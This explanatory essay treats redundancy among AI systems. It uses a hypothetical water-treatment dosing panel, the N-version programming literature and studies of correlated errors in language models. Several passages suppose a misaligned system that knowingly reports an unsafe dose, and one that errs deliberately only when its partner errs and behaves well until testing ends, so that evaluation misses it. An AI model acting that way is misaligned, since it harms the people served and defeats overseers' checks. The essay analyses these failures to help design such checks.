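# Diversity of errors and diversity of goals among AI systems

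## What it means for AI systems to differ in their mistakes or in their goals

An organisation that relies on an AI system for something important will often want other systems to check it. Engineers use the term redundancy for having more than one system that can do a job, so that the job still gets done if one fails. Redundancy helps little if all the systems fail on the same occasions, and copies of one program will make the same mistakes. So whoever assembles a set of AI systems has a reason to make them differ.

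AI systems can also have different goals, which may lead them to work against one another or against the people who run them. If they have different working habits, they may fail to cooperate even though each works well on its own. Someone who tries to get systems that make different mistakes may also get systems with different goals and incompatible habits.

### Three checks on one dose

A water treatment plant is a good example because part of the example is already real. River water carries particles too fine to settle by themselves, so plants add a coagulant, a chemical that makes the particles clump and sink. The right dose changes with the weather. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes the manual method, in which an operator compares the result of a laboratory test with a reference table, sets the dose by hand, and can need more than 30 minutes to respond to a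 sudden change in the river.

K-water, South Korea's public water corporation, has automated this job at its Hwaseong plant. Sensors measure the water's temperature, acidity, cloudiness and electrical conductivity. Software then sorts the water into one of ten types, predicts the dose and injects it, repeating the analysis every one to five minutes. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant Background*, a flattering case study from the scheme that certified the plant, credits the system with cutting chemical use by 14% and ending reliance on manual intervention in a crisis. A summary by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government describes human involvement in setting injection rates as minimal, but lists 25 employees at the plant.

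Some years later, the staff at a plant might all have lost the skill to run the dosing unaided. Three AI systems each calculate the coagulant dose, and the plant injects whatever dose at least two of them report. After a storm muddies the river, the correct dose is 40 milligrams per litre, but all three systems report 20.

The first system reports 20 because silt has coated its sensor probe and made the water look clear, and 20 would be the right dose for clear water. The second system has read its sensor correctly and calculated that safe water needs 40, but it reports 20 because it puts cost before safety and the lower dose is cheaper. The third has also calculated 40 and puts safety first, but it reports doses in kilograms per hour, while the others use milligrams per litre. At the plant's flow of 500 cubic metres an hour, 40 milligrams per litre is 20 kilograms an hour, so the third system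 also reports 20.

The vote is unanimous and wrong, for three unrelated reasons.

A well-chosen set of systems can compensate for a fault like the silted probe. Another system with the same aim but a different probe would probably get the storm right and make a mistake on some other day. This is *error diversity*, in which systems with the same task and aim make their mistakes on different cases or in different directions. The cost-cutting system is an example of *goal diversity*, in which systems would choose different outcomes even if they agreed on all the facts. Giving it more information about the river will not help, because it is already right about the river. The system that reports in kilograms per hour differs from the others in a *convention*, a habit of acting or communicating that works only if others share it.

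### Why conventions need a category of their own

The mismatch of units is in a sense also a mistake, a false belief about what the other systems expect. But the right convention depends on what the other systems use, while the facts about the river do not. Kilograms per hour is a good unit, and there would have been no problem if the other two systems had used it. The remedies also differ, because a designer wants mistakes to vary from system to system but conventions to match.

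*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small driving experiment in which two AI systems had the same goal but had learned conflicting rules. Both were copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model from 2022. One was given extra training on American driving rules, under which cars yield to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, under which they yield to the left. Each copy had therefore learned what was correct in its own country. A separate vision model described each road scene to both copies, and each then chose an action. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training.

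The experiment shows that training can make each member of a pair more expert while making the pair perform worse together. It used only forty simulated scenes and an old model, so it is weak evidence of how often this would happen on a road or in a plant. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating, and they think the remaining danger lies in situations where there is no time or channel to communicate.

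The same work sorts failures into categories that roughly fit the water plant. A failure to cooperate is *miscoordination* if the systems have the same goal and *conflict* if their goals differ. Hammond and colleagues treat harm from plain incompetence separately.

They also define "the same goal" strictly. Two agents share a goal only if they rank outcomes identically, like teammates who win or lose together. Two agents who both want a prize that only one can win do not share a goal, although the same sentence describes what each of them wants. This matters for anyone who writes instructions for AI systems, because identical wording can give two systems different goals. If two water plants draw coagulant from one depot, and each plant's system is instructed to "keep this plant's water safe", each system will want the last delivery for its own plant when the depot runs low.

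### Differences in belief and differences in value

Engineers had a meaning for "diversity" well before AI systems became candidates for this kind of work. The glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines it as the presence of two or more independent systems that perform one identified function and have different attributes, so as to reduce the chance that a common cause disables them all. The attributes might be working principles, design teams or manufacturers. For example, a protection system might act on both a pressure limit and a temperature limit. Diversity is meant to guard against common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate systems fail together.

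That definition assumes that the components share a function. The assumption is safe for switches and valves, even from different manufacturers, because they have no aims. But an AI system from a second developer may prefer a different outcome from the first system.

Work on human groups helps supply the missing half of the vocabulary. Scott Page, who studies complex systems at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Difference* (2007) that groups with varied ways of thinking can solve problems and make predictions better than uniform groups of able people. Page divides ways of thinking into four kinds of tools: perspectives (ways of representing a problem), interpretations (ways of sorting things into categories), heuristics (ways of generating solutions) and predictive models (ways of inferring cause and effect). Hwaseong's ten types of raw water are an interpretation in this sense,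 and the formula that turns a type into a dose is a predictive model. Another system that sorted the same water by season and used a different formula would go wrong on different days.

The second part of Page's book sets out the benefits of varied tools. The third part, "Diverse Values: A Conflict of Interests (or Is It)?", turns to people who want different things. There Page draws the distinction that matters most for AI systems, between fundamental preferences, which concern outcomes, and instrumental preferences, which concern the means of getting them (p. 240). Two engineers who both want safe water may disagree over whether to add coagulant or slow the filters. They have the same fundamental preferences, and their instrumental preferences differ only because they hold different beliefs about how the plant works. If one of them would accept cloudier water to save money, they differ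 in fundamental preferences, or values. Page holds that only a difference in values creates a problem, and that a difference in beliefs can be useful. The heading ends in a question because he also argues that different values lead people to acquire different skills.

Error diversity corresponds roughly to differences in belief, and goal diversity to differences in value. Page's two-part distinction works well enough for the people he writes about, who can explain themselves to one another and mostly share a language and its units. Among AI systems it leaves a gap, because two systems can share every value and every belief about the river and still misdose the water through mismatched conventions.

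### Disagreement does not reveal its cause

Suppose a fourth system joins the panel and reports 40. Its answer differs from each of the other three by the same amount. The numbers alone can't distinguish a disagreement caused by silt on a probe from one caused by a preference for cheap water or a mismatch of units. Page observes that people, too, end up disagreeing about what to do whether they differ in their values or only in their beliefs.

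To tell the causes apart, someone has to change something and see whether each system's answer changes. If a technician cleans the probe, the first system's answer changes to 40. The second system's answer stays the same after cleaning and changes only when coagulant becomes cheaper or the developer changes how much weight the system gives to cost. The third system's output needs a label.

In real cases, differences in goals and differences in beliefs are harder to tell apart. The second system might defend the low dose with a factual argument, for instance that the river will clear within the hour, and then a difference in goals looks like a difference in beliefs. Conversely, a system with the right priorities that falsely believes the coagulant tank is nearly empty will seem to care too much about saving coagulant.

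The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 followed a disagreement whose cause nobody found for months. According to NASA's investigation board, the spacecraft occasionally fired small thrusters to shed momentum from its flywheels, and each firing slightly changed its path. A program on the ground reported the strength of these pushes in pound-seconds. The navigation software read the figures as newton-seconds, the unit the written specification required, so it underestimated each push by a factor of 4.45. The software on board the spacecraft used the correct units throughout.

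The navigators estimated the craft's path from distance measurements, from Doppler measurements (which give speed along the line of sight), and from both together. The Doppler-only estimates consistently put the craft closer to Mars than the others did, which was a warning. Staff had worried about discrepancies since the spring but reported some of the evidence only informally, and nobody resolved the discrepancies. The craft was supposed to make its first pass 226 kilometres above the planet and could not survive below about 80 kilometres. A later reconstruction put the pass at 57 kilometres. Engineers discovered the unit mismatch on 29 September, six days after the loss.

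Another detail in the board's account is relevant to connecting AI systems to one another. For the first four months of the flight, the navigators did not use the thruster files because they had format errors and wrong data about the craft's orientation. People noticed those faults and worked to fix them, but the wrong unit remained, presumably because a value in the wrong unit still looks like a valid number.

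### Where the differences come from

Developers train most current AI systems in two broad stages. In the first, they train a model on enormous amounts of text, images and other data to produce a *base model*. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, so few organisations do it, and many products are built on the same few base models. The second stage, *post-training*, shapes the base model's behaviour, skills and character. For instance, developers show the model worked examples, or reward it for answers that people prefer or that a program can check.

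A water company that buys dosing assistants from three suppliers may have bought the same base model three times, along with any errors about muddy rivers it learned from its data. Shin lists 43 K-water plants, and if a single dosing model served them all, one flaw could affect 43 water supplies in the same week of storms. However, Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems derived from one base model may find it easier to reason about one another, which should help with conventions. Saying that systems are alike is therefore incomplete, and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah advises people to specify in what respect they are alike.

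Several models form an *ensemble* when someone combines their outputs into one answer, by a vote, an average or some other rule. The voting panel at the imaginary plant is an ensemble. A spare system that runs only when the main one breaks down provides redundancy but isn't part of an ensemble.

*Misaligned* is a looser word. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington think tank, applies it to any AI system whose behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. That covers both a chatbot that advises someone to walk to the car wash and one that lies in pursuit of a deeper goal. It also covers the system with the silted probe, so it blurs the distinction between mistakes and goals, which matters when systems have to back one another up. It is better to use the word more narrowly, for a system that pursues an aim its developers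 or users did not intend.

In that sense, the cost-cutting system is misaligned if the company wanted safety first. Saving money is a legitimate aim. Shin puts K-water's savings on chemicals and disinfection at $1.94 million a year, and nothing suggests that K-water compromises safety to achieve them. But a developer who rewarded a system for savings and measured safety badly could produce a misaligned one by accident. Misalignment also does not imply goal diversity. If all three systems put cost first, all three are misaligned but have the same goals.

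### The design aim

The aim for a set of AI systems, then, is shared goals, enough shared conventions to work together, and mistakes that do not coincide.

Shared goals help only if they are the right goals. Three systems that all aim to cut costs would choose the wrong dose however clean their probes were. The systems need common conventions only where they exchange information, so each can calculate in any units as long as they all exchange doses in the same one. Making mistakes on different days protects the water only if there is a way to use the systems' disagreement, such as a sensible voting rule or an alarm that somebody answers.

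A developer who changes a system's data or training to vary its mistakes may also change its goals or its conventions for communicating, because the same data and training shape all three. Experiments are needed to find out how far a developer can vary one while holding the others fixed.

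## How much protection independent mistakes give

Even when a set of systems shares its goals and conventions, the designer has to work out how much a second or third system reduces the risk. Suppose two dosing systems each get the dose wrong 1% of the time, in a plant where harm follows only if both are wrong at once. If their mistakes are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other, the probability that both are wrong is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. On this calculation, adding the second system reduces the risk of harm by a factor of 100.

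A majority vote among three such systems is wrong when at least two of them are wrong. The probability of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) use mathematics from the 1980s to reject the shortcut of multiplying two systems' failure rates as if their failures were independent. The shortcut would avoid a great deal of testing. In *Modelling software design diversity*, a review for engineers, they calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 takes about 4,600 test cases without a failure. At one in 10,000 it takes 46,000, and by the same arithmetic one in a million would take about 4.6 million. If failures were independent, a designer could instead test two systems to one in 1,000 each and claim one in a million for the pair.

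### Why separately built systems still fail together

Engineers had by then begun to use *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote combines the outputs. In a NASA memorandum, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) considered the population of programs that programmers might write to one specification. The difficulty of a case x can be measured by θ(x), the proportion of that population that would fail on it.

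Now pick two programs at random from the population. On any one case, both fail with probability θ(x)². In use, though, the programs meet a mixture of easy and hard cases, and the average of θ² is larger than the square of the average:

probability that both fail = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the naive figure. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from case to case and is never negative, so the true figure is never better than the naive one.

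Suppose the river at the water plant is muddy a tenth of the time. Each system has a 10% chance of a wrong dose in muddy water and no chance of one in clear water, so each is wrong 1% of the time, as before. In muddy water both are wrong 10% × 10% = 1% of the time, so overall both are wrong 0.1% of the time, ten times the naive figure. The formula gives the same result: the squared mean (0.01² = 0.0001) plus the variance (0.0009) is 0.001.

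Neither system copied the other here, and when the water is known to be muddy, a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. But when the state of the water is unknown, a mistake by the first system is evidence that the river is muddy, which raises the chance of a mistake by the second from 1% to 10%. Eckhardt and Lee prove that failures are independent overall only if every case that can arise is equally difficult, which is true of few real tasks. So keeping two development teams apart, which is what people often mean by building systems "independently", does not make the failures of their systems statistically independent.

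Two programs can fail together far more than ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, one program fails on 0.58% of demands and a random pair fails together on 0.37%. If the failures were independent, the pair would fail together on about 0.003%.

Majority voting also makes failure more likely on the hardest cases, those that most of the possible systems get wrong. If 60% of the possible systems would fail on a case, one system chosen at random fails 60% of the time, while a majority of three fails 65% of the time. With more voters, the failure rate climbs towards 100%. Adding systems therefore helps only on cases that most of the possible systems get right.

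### Systems that find different cases difficult

Eckhardt and Lee drew both programs from one population, as if every team worked in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two programs come from different development methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The variance then becomes a covariance, which measures whether the cases that are hard for A are also hard for B:

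probability that both fail = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance between two systems' errors can be negative, so a designer who picks methods well can in principle get more protection than independent errors would give. Suppose method A produces systems that err only in muddy water, and method B produces systems that err only when algae bloom, each 10% of the time in those conditions. If mud and algae each occur a tenth of the time and never together, each system is wrong 1% of the time, but the two are never wrong at once. Independent errors would coincide 0.01% of the time, so the covariance is −0.0001.

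Nobody should count on negative covariance in advance, because Littlewood and colleagues found no way to justify assuming it in a real application. They suspected that it might be little more than a mathematical curiosity. They do report one set of programs that showed it, but from a contrived experiment with seeded errors.

Mixing methods has a more modest benefit that is easier to defend. Whatever the covariance, a mixed pair fails together no more often than all-A and all-B pairs do on average, because the average of θ_A × θ_B can't exceed the average of their squares. But the better of the two uniform pairs may still beat the mixed pair. If method B's systems are much less reliable, two systems made by A could be the better choice, even if A and B fail on very different cases.

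Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for assigning methods when two out of three votes decide, as at the imaginary plant. To see why, suppose mud, algae and ice each affect the river 0.5% of the time and never coincide. One system mishandles mud and algae, another algae and ice, and the third mud and ice, so each is wrong 1% of the time. But whenever one of these conditions occurs, two of the three systems are wrong. The vote can therefore fail 1.5% of the time, and the plant would do better to run any one system alone. The same three systems would give excellent protection if any disagreement stopped the dosing and alerted an engineer, since one of them is always right.

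### The experiment with 27 programs

These models show that failures should coincide more often than multiplication predicts, but not how much more often for a real task. The best-known measurement is in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program to the same requirements to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another.

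Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before the experimenters accepted it. Each got a different set, so that the screening would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. The experimenters then ran every version on one million further tests and compared its 241 outputs per test with those of a trusted reference program. All the students also had to use one supplied function for comparing decimal numbers, so that harmless differences in rounding conventions would not look like mistakes, as they had in an earlier experiment.

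The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 if their failures had been independent, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. Eight programs failed together on two of those tests.

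Programmers at both universities made some of the same mistakes, and some of these were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not when precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

On average, voting still reduced failures. The average version failed about 700 times in a million, while the average majority vote of three failed about 40 times, a roughly 17-fold improvement. The published failure counts imply that if failures had been independent, the vote would have failed only about once in a million, or roughly 40 times less often than it did. Littlewood and colleagues also point out that some of the voting trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

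### The dispute over what the experiment showed

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They called the programming process casual and said that a disciplined one would have removed most of the faults. They cited a UCLA study of six programs in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. One former student, Mark Joseph, also objected to the definition of failure. He argued that if a majority of versions are wrong in different ways, the vote produces no wrong answer.

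Nearly five years after their first paper, Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that their programs had lower failure rates than any the UCLA group had published. They argued that counting identical faults was irrelevant, because a vote fails when programs fail on the same input, and different faults can cause that. They found no sign that the UCLA study had tested for independence. They added that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

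Joseph's objection is stronger than their reply allows. They replied that a system has failed if it gives no answer when one is needed, which is true of an aircraft about to land. But at a water plant where somebody can still take over, getting three different doses would be a useful warning that something was wrong, while getting the same wrong dose three times would be a disaster. This is a reason to measure whether systems give the same wrong answers, as well as whether they err on the same cases.

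The evidence favours Knight and Leveson on the central point. They report that a later NASA experiment, with 20 programs from four universities, also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently, and that the team included John Kelly, one of their critics. They claimed only that the hypothesis failed for their problem and that nobody should calculate the safety of a critical system by assuming independence. However, Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005) still described fault correlation as open to debate in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Michael Lyu had also been one of Knight and Leveson's critics.

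Programs written by AI systems also fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same missile specification to AI agents and found 429 coincident failures, compared with the 115 expected under independence. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that a vote of three AI-written programs achieved 43% of the gain expected under independence.

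### How many systems a correlated set is worth

When systems produce numbers, such as doses, and the plant uses their average, one formula converts a correlated set into an equivalent number of independent systems. Suppose each of n systems has errors of the same typical size, centred on zero, and the errors of every pair have correlation r. The value of r is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. If the variance of one system's error is v, the variance of the error in the average is

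v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With m independent systems it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of systems:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Error correlation r | Effective number, 3 systems | Effective number, 10 systems | Limit for any number of systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

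The last column is 1/r. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand systems are worth less than two independent ones, so spending money on lowering r will usually do more than spending it on further systems. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found more generally that combining sources with related errors is worth as much as combining a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each extra source can fall very quickly.

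The formula is easy to misuse, because it concerns the typical error of an average and many designers care about rare joint failures. In the muddy-river example, the correlation between the two systems' failures is only about 0.09. The effective number is then 1.83, which looks close to a full two, yet the systems fail together ten times as often as independent ones would. For two systems that each fail with probability p, the right calculation is

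probability that both fail = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With p = 0.01 and r = 0.09, this gives 0.0001 + 0.0009, or 0.1% as before. In the general form given by Littlewood and colleagues, the probability that any two particular programs both fail is the product of their failure rates plus the covariance of their failures.

When r is much larger than p, the second term dominates, and adding the second system multiplies the failure rate by roughly r. A correlation of 0.09 therefore limits the improvement to about elevenfold, however reliable each system is. This matters most for very reliable systems. If each fails once in a million cases, even a correlation of 0.001 makes joint failures about a thousand times as common as they would be if the systems failed independently.

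### When disagreement improves an average

The effective number depends on a correlation that somebody has to estimate over many cases. Another result holds exactly, on every single case, for any set of estimates. It is the *ambiguity decomposition*, from Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, who were combining neural networks, programs that learn a numerical relationship from examples. Their "ambiguity" is the spread of the estimates around their own average:

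squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared spread

Suppose the correct dose is 10 milligrams per litre and two systems estimate 8 and 14. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. Their mean estimate is 11, and each estimate is 3 away from it, so the average squared distance from the mean is 9. The formula gives 10 − 9 = 1 for the squared error of the mean, which matches because 11 is off by 1.

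If the first estimate is 12 instead of 8, it is still off by 2 and the other is still off by 4, so the average squared error remains 10. But both estimates are now too high, so the spread falls to 1 and the mean of 13 has a squared error of 9. Each system is as accurate as before, but the combined answer is three times as far from the right dose. Error diversity therefore includes mistakes in different directions as well as mistakes on different cases.

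Because the spread can't be negative, the squared error of the mean estimate is never larger than the average squared error of the individual estimates. But the mean can easily be less accurate than the best individual estimate. If the true value is 10 and the estimates are 10 and 14, the first estimate is exact and the mean is off by 2.

More disagreement is not always better either. If the estimates were 8 and 20, the spread would be 36, four times as large as in the first example, but the average squared error would rise to 52. The mean would be 14, with a squared error of 16. Training systems to disagree helps only if the spread grows by more than the average squared error does.

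Krogh and Vedelsby also used the fact that measuring the spread doesn't require knowing the right answers. An operator could record it every day from the systems' outputs alone. This convenience is hazardous when the systems might have different goals.

### One shared target and failures that nobody chose

All these calculations assume that the same answer is correct for every system. The missile experiment was designed this way, with 27 programs that Knight and Leveson say should all produce the same output from the same input. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, every program is written to a common specification. The target in the ambiguity decomposition is likewise a single number.

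Suppose the system that reported 14 aims for the clearest possible water at any price. The plant wants 10, but 14 is exactly right for the system's aim. The average squared spread is still 9, as it was when the 14 was a mistake. The decomposition holds for any target, so it can't be used to determine which target is right. The mean of 11 has a squared error of 1 against a target of 10 and 9 against a target of 14.

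Over many days, honest mistakes in different directions tend to cancel out, but a system with another aim shifts the dose in the same direction every day. Adding more systems that share that aim moves the average dose further from the plant's target.

The calculations also treat failures as accidental. Eckhardt and Lee assume that cases arrive at random and that a program, once written, either fails on a given case or doesn't, regardless of what the other programs do. A system that pursues a different outcome may deliberately give a wrong dose, and it can choose when to do so.

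If one of the two systems in the earlier example, each wrong 1% of the time, has a harmful goal and can tell when the other has made a mistake, it can give the right dose whenever the other is right and a wrong dose whenever the other is wrong. Each system still scores 99% when tested alone. Together they fail 1% of the time, a hundred times the 0.01% expected if their mistakes were independent, so the harmful system adds no protection. If it also behaves well until testing is over, the measured correlation between their mistakes will be zero.

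## Checking whether AI systems make the same mistakes

Each of these calculations requires a figure for error correlation, which evaluators have to measure by giving the systems the same cases and comparing their mistakes. This test can reveal only unintentional mistakes.

### Collecting the answers

The test cases should resemble those the backup will handle. At the water plant, that means readings taken during storms, and a thousand readings from clear water would be nearly useless. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), for example, groups of language models erred together far more on two sets of factual questions than on tests of mathematics and reasoning. Their errors often became even more correlated when the models debated or passed answers down a chain, so the test should also connect the systems the way the plant will connect them.

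Checks for shared mistakes should give extra weight to hard cases, where AI models may be more likely to fail together. Nogueira and colleagues measured how often programs written by twelve AI models failed the same tests, using a score where 0 means the failures were independent. The score was 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on extreme ones, such as the largest input a problem allows. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because the score grows with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many tests with extreme inputs.

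The tester should record every answer, not just whether it was right, because it is more dangerous for two systems to give the same wrong dose than different wrong doses. Asking each question several times also helps, because language models choose their words partly at random.

Some apparent similarity comes from the test itself. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that the largest shared pattern among 24 models, beyond overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, and that this pattern depended on one small model. Shuffling the answer options exposes such a preference. Marking can also mislead. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) describes a marking program that picked out the first letter in each reply and misjudged one wordy model's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

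When every system fails a test case, the case itself may be flawed. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) audited 639 tasks for AI agents, which use software tools to work through a task in many steps. There were 125 tasks that no agent had honestly solved. Reviewers accepted only 78 of these as real failures and rejected others for faults such as ambiguous wording or broken checking programs.

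### Three measures of shared mistakes

The rate at which two AI systems agree is a poor measure of whether they make the same mistakes. Two systems that are each right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent, will agree on at least 81% of cases because both are right on that many.

The simplest remedy is to look only at questions that both models got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counting how often the two models gave the same wrong answer. When a question has four options, three are wrong, so random errors would match a third of the time.

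Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed *chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement*, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its own stated probabilities. Two models that split 51–49 and 49–51 between two options therefore count as nearly alike, although their top answers differ. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from independent models. If the models assign average probabilities of a and b to the right answer, and there are k options, chance agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1). If a supplier doesn't reveal a model's probabilities, the tester can assign 100% to the answer the model gives.

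*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) introduces the newest measure, *correlated wrong-answer agreement*. Tieman and Markou asked 38 models each question five times, which gives up to 25 pairings of answers per question for any two models. The measure is the fraction of pairings with at least one wrong answer in which both answers are the same wrong answer. They then correct for chance with a formula of the same form as CAPA's. They calculate chance agreement by multiplying how often independent models with these error rates would both be wrong, given that one is, by how often the wrong answers of all the other models match.

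This example shows how the measures can differ. Suppose two dosing systems each choose among four doses in 100 storms, and each is wrong in 10. The table shows three ways their errors might overlap, assuming that each system always repeats its answer and that wrong answers from other systems match half the time.

| Pair | Storms both get wrong | Same wrong dose | Error correlation | Agreement when both wrong | CAPA | Correlated wrong-answer agreement (corrected) |
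|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 0.44 | 80% | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 0.44 | 20% | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Plain error correlation doesn't distinguish A from B, although B's systems would disagree visibly in four of their five joint failures. If we measure only how often systems agree when both are wrong, C looks worst because of one coincidence between systems that fail independently. CAPA ranks the pairs sensibly, but it also counts agreement on right answers. Tieman and Markou object to this because, they argue, redundancy is about what happens when something fails. Their own measure, as they acknowledge, combines how often both systems fail with how often they choose the same wrong answer, so B and C score almost the same although B's systems fail together five times as often. Reporting the two quantities separately is safer.

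The measures also treat plausible wrong answers differently. CAPA assumes that independent errors spread evenly over the wrong options, so one very plausible wrong dose makes every pair of systems look alike. Tieman and Markou discount shared wrong answers that the other models also give. This is reasonable for finding unusually similar pairs, but a wrong dose that all the systems tend to choose still wins the vote. A designer should therefore keep the uncorrected figure as well.

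Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to screen pairs of models before a set of cases with known answers is available. They used a compression program to estimate how many regularities two models share in their ordinary writing. Corrected wrong-answer agreement averaged 0.167 for the pairs that shared most and 0.086 for those that shared least. Similarity of meaning didn't help predict agreement, which was about 0.14 for both the most and least similar pairs. The link between shared regularities and agreement is modest, and they did not test whether choosing dissimilar pairs makes a better ensemble.

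### What comparisons of pairs leave out

Pairwise error correlations do not determine how often a majority of systems is wrong. Suppose three systems are each wrong on 20 of 100 cases, and any two of them are both wrong on 10. Every pairwise error correlation is then 0.375. If the ten shared cases are the same for every pair, all three systems fail on them, and a majority is wrong on 10 cases. If each pair instead has its own ten, the three never all fail at once, but a majority is wrong on 30 cases.

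Chen points out that no pairwise figure can determine how often a whole set of models fails together, and gives evidence that this matters in practice. All 67 models missed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), whereas a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 17 problems were missed by every model, but counting joint failures of the whole set requires no further testing once the answers are collected.

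### How alike the errors of language models are

Kim and colleagues analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a second collection, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even after controlling for company. Two models with no publicly stated connection, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and gave the same wrong answer on all but about four of them.

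These models are long out of date, but if more accurate models continue to make more similar mistakes, that is worrying, because designers will want to use the best systems available. Goel and colleagues found the same trend. They also had nine models mark other models' free-text answers, and each marker was more generous to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after allowing for accuracy. Nogueira and colleagues found the reverse for code: stronger models' failures were less like those of other models. They recorded which tests a program failed but not what it output, so the two results may be compatible, though even then the trend need not hold in every case.

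Forecasts need a different calculation because each answer is a probability. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three models, each from a different company, 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.771, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The effective-number formula makes the three models equivalent to about 1.18 independent forecasters, and three people equivalent to 1.9 to 2.5. Some models may have been trained on text that included the outcomes, but the correlation was still 0.781 after removing the 27% of questions that looked most likely to have this problem.

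The comparison with people is probably too harsh. Two forecasters who answer 50% to everything have perfectly correlated errors, since they miss by the same amount on every question. The range for people also comes from earlier research, not from these 568 questions, and the models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) are dated. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) avoids most of the problem of luck, because its three models had to establish what had already happened. Their error correlations were somewhat lower, from 0.53 to 0.69.

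*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared the errors of 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The models' average errors on each question correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 when extreme values had less influence. The errors in two single answers correlated at 0.91 when both came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. A different model therefore gives a better second opinion than the same model asked again, though still far from an independent one.

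### Why a vote of fifteen models lost to one

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly.

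Manrique and colleagues blame correlated errors for the vote's failure and conclude that the group "knows" answers that voting can't recover. But the 98.4% is weak evidence of knowledge, because fifteen models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and the average accuracy of 0.746, so someone who didn't know which model was best would have gained from using it. Correlated errors only partly explain why it lost to the best model. Weak models also had equal votes, and the weakest was right on only 58% of the questions. Chen saw the same effect in 455 trios of models, whose votes on a hard test were on average 10 points less accurate than their best member. When the models were similarly accurate, a mixed trio beat three answers from the single best model by about 2.7 points.

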